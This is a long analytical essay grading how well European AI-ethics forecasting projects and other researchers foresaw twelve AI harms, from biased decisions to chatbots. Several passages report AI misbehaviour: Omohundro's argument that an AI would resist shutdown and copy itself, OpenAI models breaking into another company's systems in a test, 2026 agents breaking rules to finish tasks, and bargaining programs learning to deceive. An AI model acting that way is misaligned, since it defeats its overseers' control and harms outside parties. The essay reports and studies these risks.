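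Wright's (2009) review of the book *Profiling the European Citizen* drew attention to its discussion of group profiles. Suppose a bank finds that most people with certain shopping habits fail to repay their loans. It may then refuse a loan to a woman with the same habits, although she always pays her debts and the bank never used her data to find the pattern. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it might not cover the profile the bank used to refuse her. Wright, who disclosed that he had worked with one of the editors, reported that contributors feared unfair judgements, discrimination and manipulation. The book includes chapters on credit scoring and on detecting fraud by employees, and a section on indirect ethnic discrimination. It counts as a mechanism match for automated decisions.

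Some contributors disagreed. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg, thought profiling threatened "fair judgement and equal treatment" more than privacy, but he wanted convincing examples and figures to show that it did serious harm. In *Implications of profiling practices on democracy and rule of law*, Hildebrandt, Gutwirth and De Hert asked whether it was a mistake to worry only about sensitive data when software could construct "intimate knowledge out of trivial data". A critic replied in FIDIS's *The effect of profiling on the rule of law*, reporting a "gut feeling" that profiling affected neither the rule of law nor democracy.

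Dwork, Hardt and colleagues explained in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that deleting race or sex from the data isn't enough to prevent discrimination, because other entries can reveal the same thing. They cited a study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual orientation of his male friends on Facebook. By the same reasoning, the Dutch tax office might still have discriminated if it had removed nationality from its risk system, since an address may reveal much the same information.

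The five computer scientists proposed a mathematical rule requiring a program to treat similar people similarly. Someone, perhaps a regulator, sets a distance *d* between each pair of applicants, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 if they are completely different. The program gives each applicant a probability of approval, and the probabilities for applicants *x* and *y* may differ by at most *d*(*x*, *y*). If two people are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Within these limits, the lender can choose the probabilities that suit it best.

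Dwork and colleagues showed that this rule guarantees nearly equal results for two groups only if the groups are similar by the chosen measure. But they thought equal results could hide unfairness. A lender could approve the right number of people from a minority but deliberately choose those least able to repay, giving the whole group a bad record. They acknowledged that the hardest part of their scheme was justifying the measure of similarity. They also expected that it would be difficult to explain a decision to the person concerned, which is still a problem with AI systems.

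### A measurement of biased advertising

Koops had asked for figures, and the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney supplied some. A search for her name had brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had been arrested, although the advertiser's database had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she tested whether this happened more often to people with names like hers.

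She took 63 first names that Americans give mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies, nearly all of them from earlier research. She found real people with these names online and searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also placed advertisements. She was interested in the advertisements for Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. Some were neutral, and others suggested that the person named had been arrested.

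On the Reuters site, 86% of the company's advertisements for people called DeShawn suggested an arrest, against 23% for people called Jill. Overall, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up such an advertisement. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Some names were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name for which 81% of the company's advertisements on Reuters suggested an arrest. On Google, 90% of the company's advertisements suggested an arrest, but more than a dozen of the white-associated first names, such as Emily and Luke, produced none of its advertisements. The company showed the advertisements whether or not it had an arrest record under the name.

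Sweeney could not establish the cause. The company told her that it had given Google the same texts for whole groups of surnames. Google's software may have learned the pattern from the public. When an advertiser supplied several texts, the software at first showed them equally often and then favoured the one that attracted the most clicks. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often after searching for a Black person's name, the software would pick up their prejudice without anyone intending it. Sweeney raised this as a question for further research, but the mechanism she described clearly matches that of software that learns to discriminate. Amazon's experimental hiring program later learned from past applications in a similar way.

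### Public data as raw material

danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, and Kate Crawford wrote an essay and didn't run an experiment. In it, boyd and Crawford (2012), in *Critical Questions for Big Data*, questioned the growing enthusiasm for collecting and analysing very large sets of data. They objected that people treated such data as objective and accurate when they often were not. They asked whether others would use the data to "track protesters and suppress speech", and wrote that personalised services "fragment the public in troubling ways". These are theme matches for false statements, surveillance and recommendation systems. The evidence for the last point is still weak.

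Their most useful argument was that being able to access data does not make every use of it acceptable. A group of researchers at Harvard had collected the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students without telling them and released the data in supposedly anonymous form. Other researchers soon found they could partly de-anonymize it. The Harvard group wanted to find general patterns, not learn about particular students. This use of data is closer to how companies train AI models than the function creep that ETICA and PRESCIENT described, so it counts as a mechanism match for personal data.

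### The people who label the data

In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers pay people small sums for small tasks, such as describing pictures. In *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (2010), Joel Ross, Lilly Irani and colleagues compared surveys of its workers over time. At first most were Americans, but a growing number were young, educated people in India. Some workers depended on the site to cover basic expenses.

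Irani and Six Silberman asked workers what they would put in a bill of rights. Of the 67 who replied, 35 complained that employers regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, which meant they weren't paid for it. The researchers then built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers rate employers, and described it in a 2013 paper.

The closest match is *Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?* (2011), by Karën Fort and Gilles Adda in France and Kevin Bretonnel Cohen in the United States. The paper criticised fellow computational linguists for using the site to produce labelled text for training language software. It reported that workers typically earned less than $2 an hour and had hardly any legal protection. More than a decade later, *Time* reported almost the same pay for people in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI.

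This is a case match for badly paid data labelling. Fort and her colleagues didn't discuss the distress of workers who must read about abuse and torture, but *The New York Times* had reported in 2010 on similar distress among people who screened pictures for internet companies. Data labelling was also important to AI's progress. The Toronto team's 2012 neural network learned from photographs that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled.

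### Researchers concerned with very capable AI

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and published a short interim report that August. Most of them doubted that machines would start improving themselves at runaway speed, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. They still recommended more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems and avoid unexpected outcomes. This recommendation shares a theme with the problem of AI agents acting outside their instructions.

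The panel had more specific concerns about crime. *The New York Times* reported in July 2009 that its members had asked what a criminal could do with speech software that could pass for a human, and what would happen if someone used AI to extract personal information from smartphones. The panel also discussed threats to jobs. The question about speech is a mechanism match for AI-aided fraud, because the criminals who defrauded Arup also used software to imitate people. The European exercises had treated fraud mostly as a matter of insecure data.

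Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the latter a co-founder of a Californian institute on the risks of advanced AI, circulated *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2011 and published it in a Cambridge handbook in 2014. The chapter begins with an imaginary bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program is not given applicants' race, but the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily. If the program is a neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is more transparent, the bank might find that it bases its recommendations partly on addresses in poor districts.

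Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that software that takes over such decisions should be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, with clear responsibility for what it does. Their example is a case match for opaque and biased decisions. They arrived at the example by reasoning alone, two years before Sweeney published her measurements.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used chess to explain why a machine might pursue a goal in ways its makers did not intend. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew its goal but could not predict its moves, because to do that they would have had to play as well as it did. This is harmless in chess, but a more general AI would choose its own means in situations its makers had never considered, so they could not check each action beforehand. This should count as a mechanism match for AI agents, although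 Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not describe a program that treats a restriction as an obstacle to work around.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had been more direct in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that unless its makers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and resist being switched off, because this would help it win. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Omohundro had no system to test his argument on, but engineers had already seen a harmless version of the problem. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One circuit passed the test by acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers.

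These authors also raised alarms that were false or that nobody can yet judge. Much of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter is about the moral status of machines and about minds far beyond human ability, and neither had caused any recorded harm by the end of 2026.

### Which misses were avoidable

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automating most of a job leaves a person to watch a machine that seldom fails, a task people do badly. Even someone trying hard cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour if little happens. She was writing about factories and aircraft, but drivers later had the same trouble with Tesla's Autopilot.

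The table gives the best grade that any European exercise achieved for each harm, and the best grade among the other works described here.

| Harm | European exercises | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated decisions | Mechanism | Case |
| 2. Face recognition | Case | Theme |
| 3. Automated driving | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| 4. Recommendation systems | Mechanism | Theme |
| 5. Fabricated images | Theme | None |
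| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | Theme | Mechanism for fraud |
| 7. False statements | Theme | Theme |
| 8. Chatbots | Mechanism for dependence | None |
| 9. Work and data | Mechanism for personal data; theme for creative work | Mechanism for personal data |
| 10. Workers | Mechanism for lost jobs; data labelling not found | Case for data labelling; theme for lost jobs |
| 11. Energy and water | Mechanism for energy; water not found | None |
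| 12. AI agents | Theme | Mechanism |

The European exercises missed the mechanisms of fraud by imitation, badly paid data labelling and agents that exceed their instructions, although other people had already described these problems in print. At least in principle, the exercises could have caught them. ETICA's researchers could not have read Sweeney or boyd and Crawford, who published after the project ended in May 2011, and the paper by Dwork and colleagues first appeared only a month before that. But Omohundro's paper, the reports on the AAAI panel and the first surveys of Mechanical Turk were available to them.

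Neither group described how fabricated sexual images, false statements, the copying of creative work or the use of water would become a problem. Most of this was foreseeable as well:

- People had been pasting celebrities' faces onto naked bodies with photo-editing software since the 1990s. A forecaster only had to suppose that this would become easier.
- Authors sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books without permission. In November 2013 a judge ruled for Google, partly because the scans turned books into data for new kinds of research.
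- By 2012 Google was cooling a data centre near Atlanta with recycled waste water to spare the local river.

False statements by AI are the one harm these researchers did not see at the time. Psychologists already knew that people trust machines too much, but nobody had a machine that could write fluently about any subject, and few people expected one within 15 years.

The exercises did better than these critics on recommendation systems, emotional dependence, lost jobs and energy, and PRESCIENT's researchers came closest to predicting wrongful arrests. But they weren't necessarily the first to see these harms. Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had been warning about attachment to machines since the mid-2000s, after watching children and old people with robotic toys. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2007 that data centres used about 1.5% of the country's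 electricity. ETICA's researchers could hardly have been the first to identify any harm, because they collected concerns that others had published.

### Why the comparison flatters the critics

The critics in the table are there because they proved right. The right-hand column combines the best results of many authors, each of whom touched on at most about four of the twelve harms. An official in 2011 would have had to pick these few works out of thousands without knowing which would matter. Hildebrandt (2018), in *Introitus*, recalled some of the "prophetic insights" in her collection from ten years earlier, but the collection also contained Koops's doubts, which an official could reasonably have found more convincing.

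The critics also had an easier task. Sweeney described something that was already happening, whereas ETICA's researchers had to predict what would happen with technologies that hardly existed. A fairer test would grade every article that a few journals on computing and society published in, say, 2008, but nobody seems to have done this. The table can therefore show that a particular harm was foreseeable, but not that critics of existing systems generally foresee more than horizon scanners do.

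### Three explanations for the misses

The scans missed more harms because their analysis was too general than because of either research funders' visions or the surprising success of deep learning, though overly general analysis doesn't explain every miss.

ETICA relied on documents written by people who applied for or handed out research money, and who mostly imagined satisfied users. That helps explain why the project's summaries mention neither telephone fraudsters nor workers paid $2 an hour to label text. But PRESCIENT's researchers and the British robotics group, who did not start from such documents, overlooked the labelling too. Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's book fits this explanation even less well. The EU funded the research behind it, and the researchers were studying profiling partly because it was necessary for ambient intelligence, the vision ETICA's experts ranked first. They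 still saw the danger of discrimination, because they asked what the technology would do to people who hadn't chosen it.

The argument for blaming general analysis is that the case matches drew on evidence about existing systems. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 real systems, and Fort and her colleagues examined one website. PRESCIENT's case match on face recognition also drew on evidence about how existing software performed with people of different races. Brey (1998) observed that computer ethicists tended to take the design of computer systems for granted and to ask only how people should use or regulate them. Researchers who ask how a program learned to recognise cats will soon find that people labelled the pictures it learned from.

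Two results don't fit this pattern. Participants in ETICA's summer school discussed concrete uses but got no case match, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky got one from an imaginary bank. The participants' examples were also mostly invented, but the participants had little information about how the systems worked. Bostrom and Yudkowsky understood machine learning well enough to see where it would go wrong. Knowing how a system works therefore seems to matter more than choosing a concrete example.

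The success of deep learning and large language models is a good explanation for why the exercises didn't foresee false statements. It also helps explain why fabricated images became so common and why capable agents arrived so soon. It can't explain why the exercises missed data labelling or fraud by imitation, which others had described before the Toronto team's result in 2012. It also doesn't excuse overlooking unlawful debts like Robodebt's, which could be produced with arithmetic alone.

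The PRACTIS survey is the best evidence against giving this explanation too much weight. Its experts predicted almost exactly when advanced AI would spread, but they did not foresee what people would do with it and rated most other technologies as bigger threats to privacy.

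## Whether the warnings changed what happened

ETICA's researchers wrote in their final report, published on CORDIS, that even an exact prediction of a technology's ethical issues would not tell anyone what to do about them. So they recommended that policymakers set up a legal framework for assessing the ethical impact of ICT, an observatory for ICT ethics, and a forum where civil society, industry and others could discuss the subject. Europe now has something like each of these. But the only area where there is good evidence that the early researchers influenced EU rules is the ethics review of EU-funded research.

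Officials heard the advice. The researchers presented it at the European Parliament in March 2011, with Google and IBM in the audience, and helped train the Commission's ethics experts and project officers that April. Stahl and Goujon were among the first outsiders to address the European Group on Ethics about its opinion on ICT. In *IT for a better future*, Stahl (2011) called the work "likely to influence EU policy". None of this shows that anyone changed a decision because of the advice.

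### Ethical impact assessments

ETICA's assessment was to cover a wide range of issues, including effects on animals and the environment, but two later laws require narrower assessments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must assess the risks before it uses personal data in dangerous ways, such as extensive profiling that leads to legal decisions about people. Under the AI Act, public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

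The GDPR's resemblance to ETICA's proposal is weak evidence of influence, because ETICA's researchers modelled their idea on existing environmental, privacy and equality assessments. Britain's data protection regulator had published a handbook on privacy impact assessment in 2007. There is a stronger case that David Wright influenced the GDPR, since the Commission paid his firm and its partners to study such assessments in 2011 and 2012. But the Commission published its draft of the GDPR in January 2012, before that project had finished.

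The European Parliament added the assessment to the AI Act in 2023; the Commission's 2021 draft did not include it. By 2023, the Dutch government had published its own human rights assessment for algorithms in response to the benefits scandal, so the scandal is a more likely source than a report from 2011.

### An observatory and a forum

The observatory was supposed to collect research and the opinions of national ethics committees, and to warn lawmakers early about issues that might need legislation. Apart from ETICA's own wiki, the nearest thing to it was Britain's ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, which Stahl helped to lead from 2017. ETICA's influence on ORBIT is documented, since ORBIT grew out of the UK Framework, which had drawn on ETICA's results. ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (2018) has researchers ask whether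 their products will be socially desirable as well as whether their methods are acceptable. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, ORBIT offered training, help with grant proposals and an open-access journal. These services were for researchers and gave lawmakers no early warnings.

Stahl also coordinated a later EU project, SHERPA. Its *How can we ensure that AI is ethical and supports human rights?* again recommended that someone "establish and maintain a knowledge base", so Europe apparently still lacked one.

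The AI incident databases record harm only after it has happened. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, modelled it on aviation's accident records. The AI Act comes closer to an early warning system, because it lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Commission if a general-purpose model seems to pose a serious risk across the EU. Nobody seems to have documented a link between ETICA and either the databases or the Act.

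ETICA's researchers wanted a forum so that technical interests would not be the only ones that counted. In 2018 the Commission set up the AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone, and a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that only four of the 52 were ethicists. He also objected that the group had dropped the term "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Again, the Commission's steps clearly resemble ETICA's proposal, but there is no known link.

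### What ethics review left out

ETICA's researchers also criticised the Commission's procedure for checking the ethics of the research it funded. In the Seventh Framework Programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist. The technical experts who judged the proposal looked at the answers, and if they saw a problem, an ethics panel reviewed the project. Stahl sorted the ethical issues ETICA had identified by whether this process would catch them, and concluded that it would miss a significant number.

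Stahl explained why in a book chapter also called *IT for a Better Future*. Ethics review came from medicine, where the people most obviously at risk are the patients in the trial. Reviewers therefore concentrated on whether participants had given informed consent, and assumed that the research itself was good. That assumption may be true of most medical research, but it is less obviously true of a new surveillance camera. Stahl called ethics review "structurally unable" to deal with most of the more interesting issues that ETICA had found.

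If a team developed software to read pupils' emotions, reviewers would ask whether the test pupils' parents had consented and whether the recordings were secure. They would have no particular reason to ask how schools might use the finished product, although it would affect far more children, whose parents had not consented.

Goujon and Rainey, who studied governance for ETICA, added that ethical advice usually came too late and served to authorise decisions already made. The EGAIS team similarly concluded in its final report, published on CORDIS, that the push to develop technology often hid the need for serious ethical thought before a project received funding.

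### Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe

The Commission made responsible research and innovation a theme throughout the next research programme, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020). Stahl, Eden and colleagues (2014), in *From computer ethics to responsible research and innovation in ICT*, thought this promising because the idea covers the products of research as well as the process.

Ethics review changed much less. It had eleven categories, none of them for AI, and a product's effects came up mainly under "potential misuse". The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2019) mentioned surveillance, big data and research that could lead to discrimination, and suggested a human rights impact assessment as a possible precaution. But its questions were about results that fell into the wrong hands or were used for unintended purposes. The Dutch tax office used its risk system for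 its intended purpose, so an applicant with a similar project could have answered every question honestly and seen no problem.

Reviewers rarely raised misuse either. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) covers one large part of Horizon 2020 that funds researchers in every field. Over seven years, the experts who screened the best proposals flagged personal data 6,748 times and misuse 195 times. Most of these proposals probably had little potential for misuse, so the low figure doesn't prove that the experts were careless. Still, De Waele and colleagues thought data protection took up so much effort that most of it should move out of ethics assessment.

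*Needed* (Novitzky 2020) reports that societal values were nearly absent from the stated objectives of 13,644 Horizon 2020 projects. A project can take ethics seriously without listing it as an objective, but the interviews supported this finding, since many researchers did not understand what "responsible research and innovation" meant.

Ethics review also failed to stop iBorderCtrl, a project that tested software that was supposed to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying to border guards. The Commission spent about €4.5 million on it between 2016 and 2019.

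The ethics requirements changed substantially with Horizon Europe, which began in 2021. In slides from that September, the European Commission (2021) marked AI as a new category of ethics issue. *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (European Commission, 2021) asks about social harm "either through intended applications or plausible alternative uses", which closes the gap in the questions on misuse. It tells applicants to consider discrimination, mass surveillance, misinformation, the labour market, and whether people might become attached or addicted to a system. Their risk assessment must also cover the period after the system is in use. These requirements include much of what Stahl had found missing ten years earlier.

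The form itself is less demanding. Horizon Europe's *Ethics Issues table* (2026) has one question on AI, which is whether the project involves it. Applicants who tick "yes" must explain any concerns about human rights and values. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) says researchers have 5,000 characters for the section that includes likely impact, and its example of a harmful impact is hazardous chemicals. But a project that fails a second ethics assessment gets no money.

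The earlier researchers' influence on the Commission's ethics guidance for AI is documented. Brey led SIENNA, an EU project on the ethics of new technologies. According to CORDIS's *Placing ethics at heart of emerging technologies*, the Commission planned to use SIENNA's guidelines on AI in its ethics reviews, and SIENNA's *Sustainability report* lists a contribution to the self-assessment for AI projects. A report for SHERPA by Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), with Brey among its writers, describes SHERPA's work as contributing to the same guidance. These are the projects' own accounts, but the Commission's guidelines on "ethics by design" also name Brey as an author. TechEthos' *Enhancement of ethical frameworks and outline of detailed ethics framework* (2023) also reproduces part of ETICA's method. There is no similar evidence that any particular forecast from 2009 to 2014 led to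 a question on the self-assessment form.

Committees that ask better questions also need members who can judge the answers. Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues surveyed 261 committee members and other experts across Europe for *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees* (2025) and found that they wanted more training on new technologies. Most committees still draw mainly on medical expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that members are often unpaid volunteers who may lack the time to review an application properly.

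This reform also has limited reach. It covers only EU-funded research, and the companies behind most of the twelve harms did not need a European grant to develop their products.

### Did early warnings limit discrimination?

The philosopher Seth Lazar believes that warnings prevented harm in at least one area. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), he writes that careless use of machine learning can discriminate against minorities, but that the actual damage has been smaller than a reader of the research "might reasonably have feared". He thinks the damage was limited because people listened to researchers, who showed how such systems would be biased, proposed ways to reduce the bias, and argued against using systems that nobody could repair.

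If Lazar is right, most of the credit belongs to people outside the European exercises. His references include *Gender Shades* and a 2018 book by Safiya Noble on racism in search engines, but nothing from ETICA. Both works are about products that people were already using. Lazar allows for this when he says that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early", but his example still supports testing products more than it supports horizon scanning.

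It is also hard to say what would have happened without the warnings. Nobody has measured how much discrimination machine learning has caused in total, and people rejected by a program seldom learn why. The damage may look small because much of it is hidden, because employers and banks adopted the technology slowly, because discrimination was already illegal, or because the danger was never as great as some of the researchers claimed. Amazon's engineers found the bias in their hiring program by 2015, before most of the research that Lazar has in mind.

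The benefits scandals are only partial evidence against his claim, which covers the Dutch risk system but not Robodebt, because Robodebt used ordinary arithmetic. Friedman and Nissenbaum had described biased software 17 years before the Dutch tax office introduced the risk system, and Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's book on profiling had come out five years before, but neither work prevented the scandal.

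Lazar could answer that the warnings became prominent only later, and Amsterdam's experience supports him. In 2023 the city tried out a program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials who knew about the benefits scandal had tested it for bias and corrected what they found. When they ran it on real applications, the bias came back in a different form, and the city abandoned the program, as *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025. Research on fairness gave the officials their tests, but the scandal probably made them willing to abandon the program.

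### The ban on emotion recognition

Lawmakers may have acted against emotion recognition, which ETICA's researchers had warned about, before it caused widespread harm. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other bodily signals in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most other uses are legal but count as high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, but not the ban, until as late as December 2027.

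The ban cannot be traced to ETICA. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include one. That June, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban, and campaigners took up the cause. In 2023 the Parliament voted for a version that also covered police and border guards, but the final law does not cover them, so a successor to iBorderCtrl could still be legal. The European Data Protection Supervisor spoke at ETICA's closing event in 2011, and the same office joined the 2021 call for a ban, but it had a different head by then, and nobody seems to have shown that the speech mattered.

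The reasons also differ. ETICA's researchers mostly feared machines that read emotions correctly. In the preamble to the AI Act, lawmakers emphasised that emotion-recognition systems are unreliable, since people and cultures express feelings in different ways. Their objection is closer to Stahl's complaint that the documents ETICA used treated emotions as something a machine could simply read.

It isn't clear how much harm the ban has prevented. The American company HireVue, which had analysed the faces of job applicants for large employers, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped. It did so after a complaint to the US consumer regulator and before the EU had a draft law. The ban also has a large gap, because it applies only to bodily signals. A chatbot may still infer loneliness or despair from what a user types, and emotional dependence on chatbots has become a serious concern.

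### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that a warning changed a product comes from a follow-up to *Gender Shades*. In 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies named in the original study and added two that it had not named, Amazon and Kairos. At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. It was 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos. Unlike the other cases, this one has a dated warning, companies that could act on it, and similar companies that the warning had not named.

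Even this evidence is only about software, and police in Detroit still arrested Robert Williams about two years after *Gender Shades* appeared. To show that a warning prevented harm, researchers would have to compare the number of people harmed with and without it. For emotion recognition, they could compare job applicants in the EU with those in Britain, which has no ban, before and after the EU's ban took effect in February 2025. For ETICA, a historian could search the files of the Commission and the Parliament for an official who cited the project when changing a draft law, and then check whether the change protected anyone. Nobody seems to have done either of these studies.

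## Later forecasts, 2018 to 2022, tested against ChatGPT and its successors

Four lists from 2018 to 2022 provide a second test of ethical horizon scanning. The European researchers of 2009 to 2014 had to guess what AI would become, but by 2018 forecasters could watch machine learning at work, and ChatGPT was only a few years away. The second test covers only harms 5 to 12, because researchers and journalists had already documented examples of the first four by 2018.

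### Who made the lists, and how

Two of the lists come from EU projects. One is from Brey's project SIENNA, which covered AI and robotics, genomics and human enhancement. In *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies*, Jansen, Brey and colleagues (2019) looked twenty years ahead but concentrated on the next five to ten. They described the technologies with the help of AI experts and existing foresight studies, then worked out who would be affected. They took the ethical issues from published literature, consultations and their own analysis. Following Brey's three levels, they examined AI in general, then products, then uses such as policing and health care.

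TechEthos, which ran from 2021 to 2023, covered climate engineering, neurotechnologies and "digital extended reality". Its researchers put language software in the last group, with virtual reality headsets, so a policymaker who read only the titles would not have known that the project dealt with chatbots. Adomaitis, Grinbaum and Lenzi (2022) completed the ethical analysis, *Identification and specification of potential ethical issues and impacts*, on 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared.

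The TechEthos team reviewed literature, interviewed eight experts about how the world would change by 2045, and studied attitudes to the future in 12 company web pages and videos, none of them about chatbots. Outside experts, including Nordmann, the critic of speculative ethics, commented on the draft. The team also drew on *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2022), an opinion Grinbaum had helped write for France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN. The committee had found few scientific studies of how chatbots' language affects people.

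The other two lists come from outside the European programmes. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked at OpenAI, based *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* on the results of a workshop in Oxford. The paper covers how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the next five years or so, but leaves out indirect effects such as unemployment. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Google's DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. DeepMind was building a large language model of its own at the time.

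The four lists are not independent. Jansen and colleagues relied on the 2018 report for much of what they wrote about misuse, and the TechEthos team repeatedly cited the DeepMind list.

### Fabricated images and fraud

The word "deepfake" came from internet users who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Jansen and colleagues expected the technology to become easier to use, and thought people would abuse it "in personal disputes to impersonate or humiliate others". Four years later, schoolboys in Almendralejo did this to girls they knew. The case matches the forecast, but the forecast was not much of a prediction, because a similar tool already existed. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, had gone on sale about two months before Jansen and colleagues finished their report for SIENNA.

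Adomaitis and colleagues also described a harm that matches a later case. They wrote that people commonly made pornographic deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, and considered this especially serious for children and vulnerable adults.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was more impressive on fraud. It predicted that software would write messages in the style of a victim's own contacts, and suggested that a machine might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. Six years later, criminals did this to rob Arup, using fake colleagues on a video call. Nobody was known to have committed such a fraud when the report was published, so this was a real forecast.

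Jansen and colleagues repeated the report's warnings about personalised phishing messages and malware that avoids detection, which is a mechanism match. DeepMind's researchers described fraudsters who would imitate a colleague or relative to ask for money. This had already happened in 2019, when the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss.

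### False statements

None of the earlier European exercises described how people would come to rely on a machine's false statements. Jansen and colleagues wrote that software could produce news stories more believable than those written by people, and that users who trust AI too much accept its output uncritically. Together these points explain the reliance, but Jansen and colleagues did not connect them, and they assumed that someone would produce the false stories on purpose. OpenAI also said it feared deliberate fabrication when it held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The section on language software by Jansen and colleagues was mostly about privacy, bias and mistranslation, so their forecast counts only as a theme match.

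The TechEthos team wrote that a language model "can generate false statements that may induce false beliefs in users", which is a mechanism match, but their example was deliberate deception, in which automated submissions distorted an American public consultation in 2017. They also discussed a patient who asks a chatbot, "Do I have cancer?" They thought the chatbot could either refuse to answer or lie, and that its manufacturer should choose between these when designing it. In practice, chatbot makers have struggled to prevent false answers.

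DeepMind's researchers explained the problem best. A language model learns which words are likely to follow others, but a likely sentence may be false. They warned that people could be harmed by following wrong medical or legal advice. This warning is a case match because, about 18 months later, a judge in New York fined lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by ChatGPT.

### Attachment to chatbots

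Jansen and colleagues foresaw that lonely people might form bonds with machines that seem to have feelings. They argued that a more convincing machine could more easily influence its user's decisions. Their forecast matches the mechanism of emotional dependence.

Adomaitis and colleagues went further because they wrote about an actual product type, the "virtual friend" that learns from its user. They observed that people treat a chatbot as if it were human even when they know it isn't, so telling them it isn't human does not remove the attachment. This observation fits Sewell Setzer's case better than the British robotics group's transparency rule does.

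TechEthos therefore gets a case match for dependence, but not for self-harm. Its researchers asked whether software should report a user who seemed suicidal, but not whether a chatbot might make such a user worse. DeepMind's researchers did consider this, citing a 2020 test in which a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 told a pretend patient that he should kill himself.

Both groups were again describing existing systems. Millions of people had already used the companion app Replika. In June 2022, while the TechEthos team was finishing its report, a Google engineer said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and the team added LaMDA to its discussion.

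### Training data, jobs and energy

On privacy, Jansen and colleagues cited a count by the computer scientist Margot Mieskes. Of 704 papers on language software, about a third used social media posts or other sensitive data, and only 3.5% of those reported making the data anonymous. This concern is a mechanism match for the taking of personal data to train AI models.

The TechEthos team added that companies outside Europe could "crawl and exploit loads of data" with little regulatory control, and that a model might reproduce copyrighted text. This too is a mechanism match, but the team's copyright concern was mainly about what models produced, whereas Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about the books the company had copied to train its models.

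Jansen and colleagues reviewed studies of automation whose estimates ranged from the loss of half of all jobs to no net loss. Most studies found that highly skilled workers were at low risk and that clerks, cashiers and drivers were among the most exposed. Yet some of the first signs of falling demand for workers appeared in writing jobs. DeepMind's researchers had foreseen that generated text might take over part of the market for human writing, and the TechEthos team quoted them, so both have a case match for lost work.

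The DeepMind list mentions the working conditions of data labellers only to exclude them, because it covers the use of language models and not how companies build them. It does include the electricity and cooling water that the models need. Adomaitis and colleagues mention the environmental impact of computing but not water.

### Agents

DeepMind's researchers excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away. This kept science fiction off their list, but it also meant leaving out AI agents that exceed their instructions. Such agents affected outsiders less than five years later.

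The TechEthos team came closer. It cited an experiment in which two programs, trained to bargain with each other, learned to deceive in pursuit of their goals, though nobody had designed them to. This is a mechanism match, because the agents of 2026 also broke rules to finish tasks. But the team did not expect chatbots to act. It explained that a chatbot that offered to look something up was only imitating human speech and would not do it, but within a year chatbots could search the web.

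### The grades

The grades for SIENNA are minimums because they are based only on its report's summary and the sections on safety, misuse, unemployment, language, emotion and the media.

| Harm | 2018 misuse report | SIENNA, 2019 | DeepMind, 2021 | TechEthos, 2022 |
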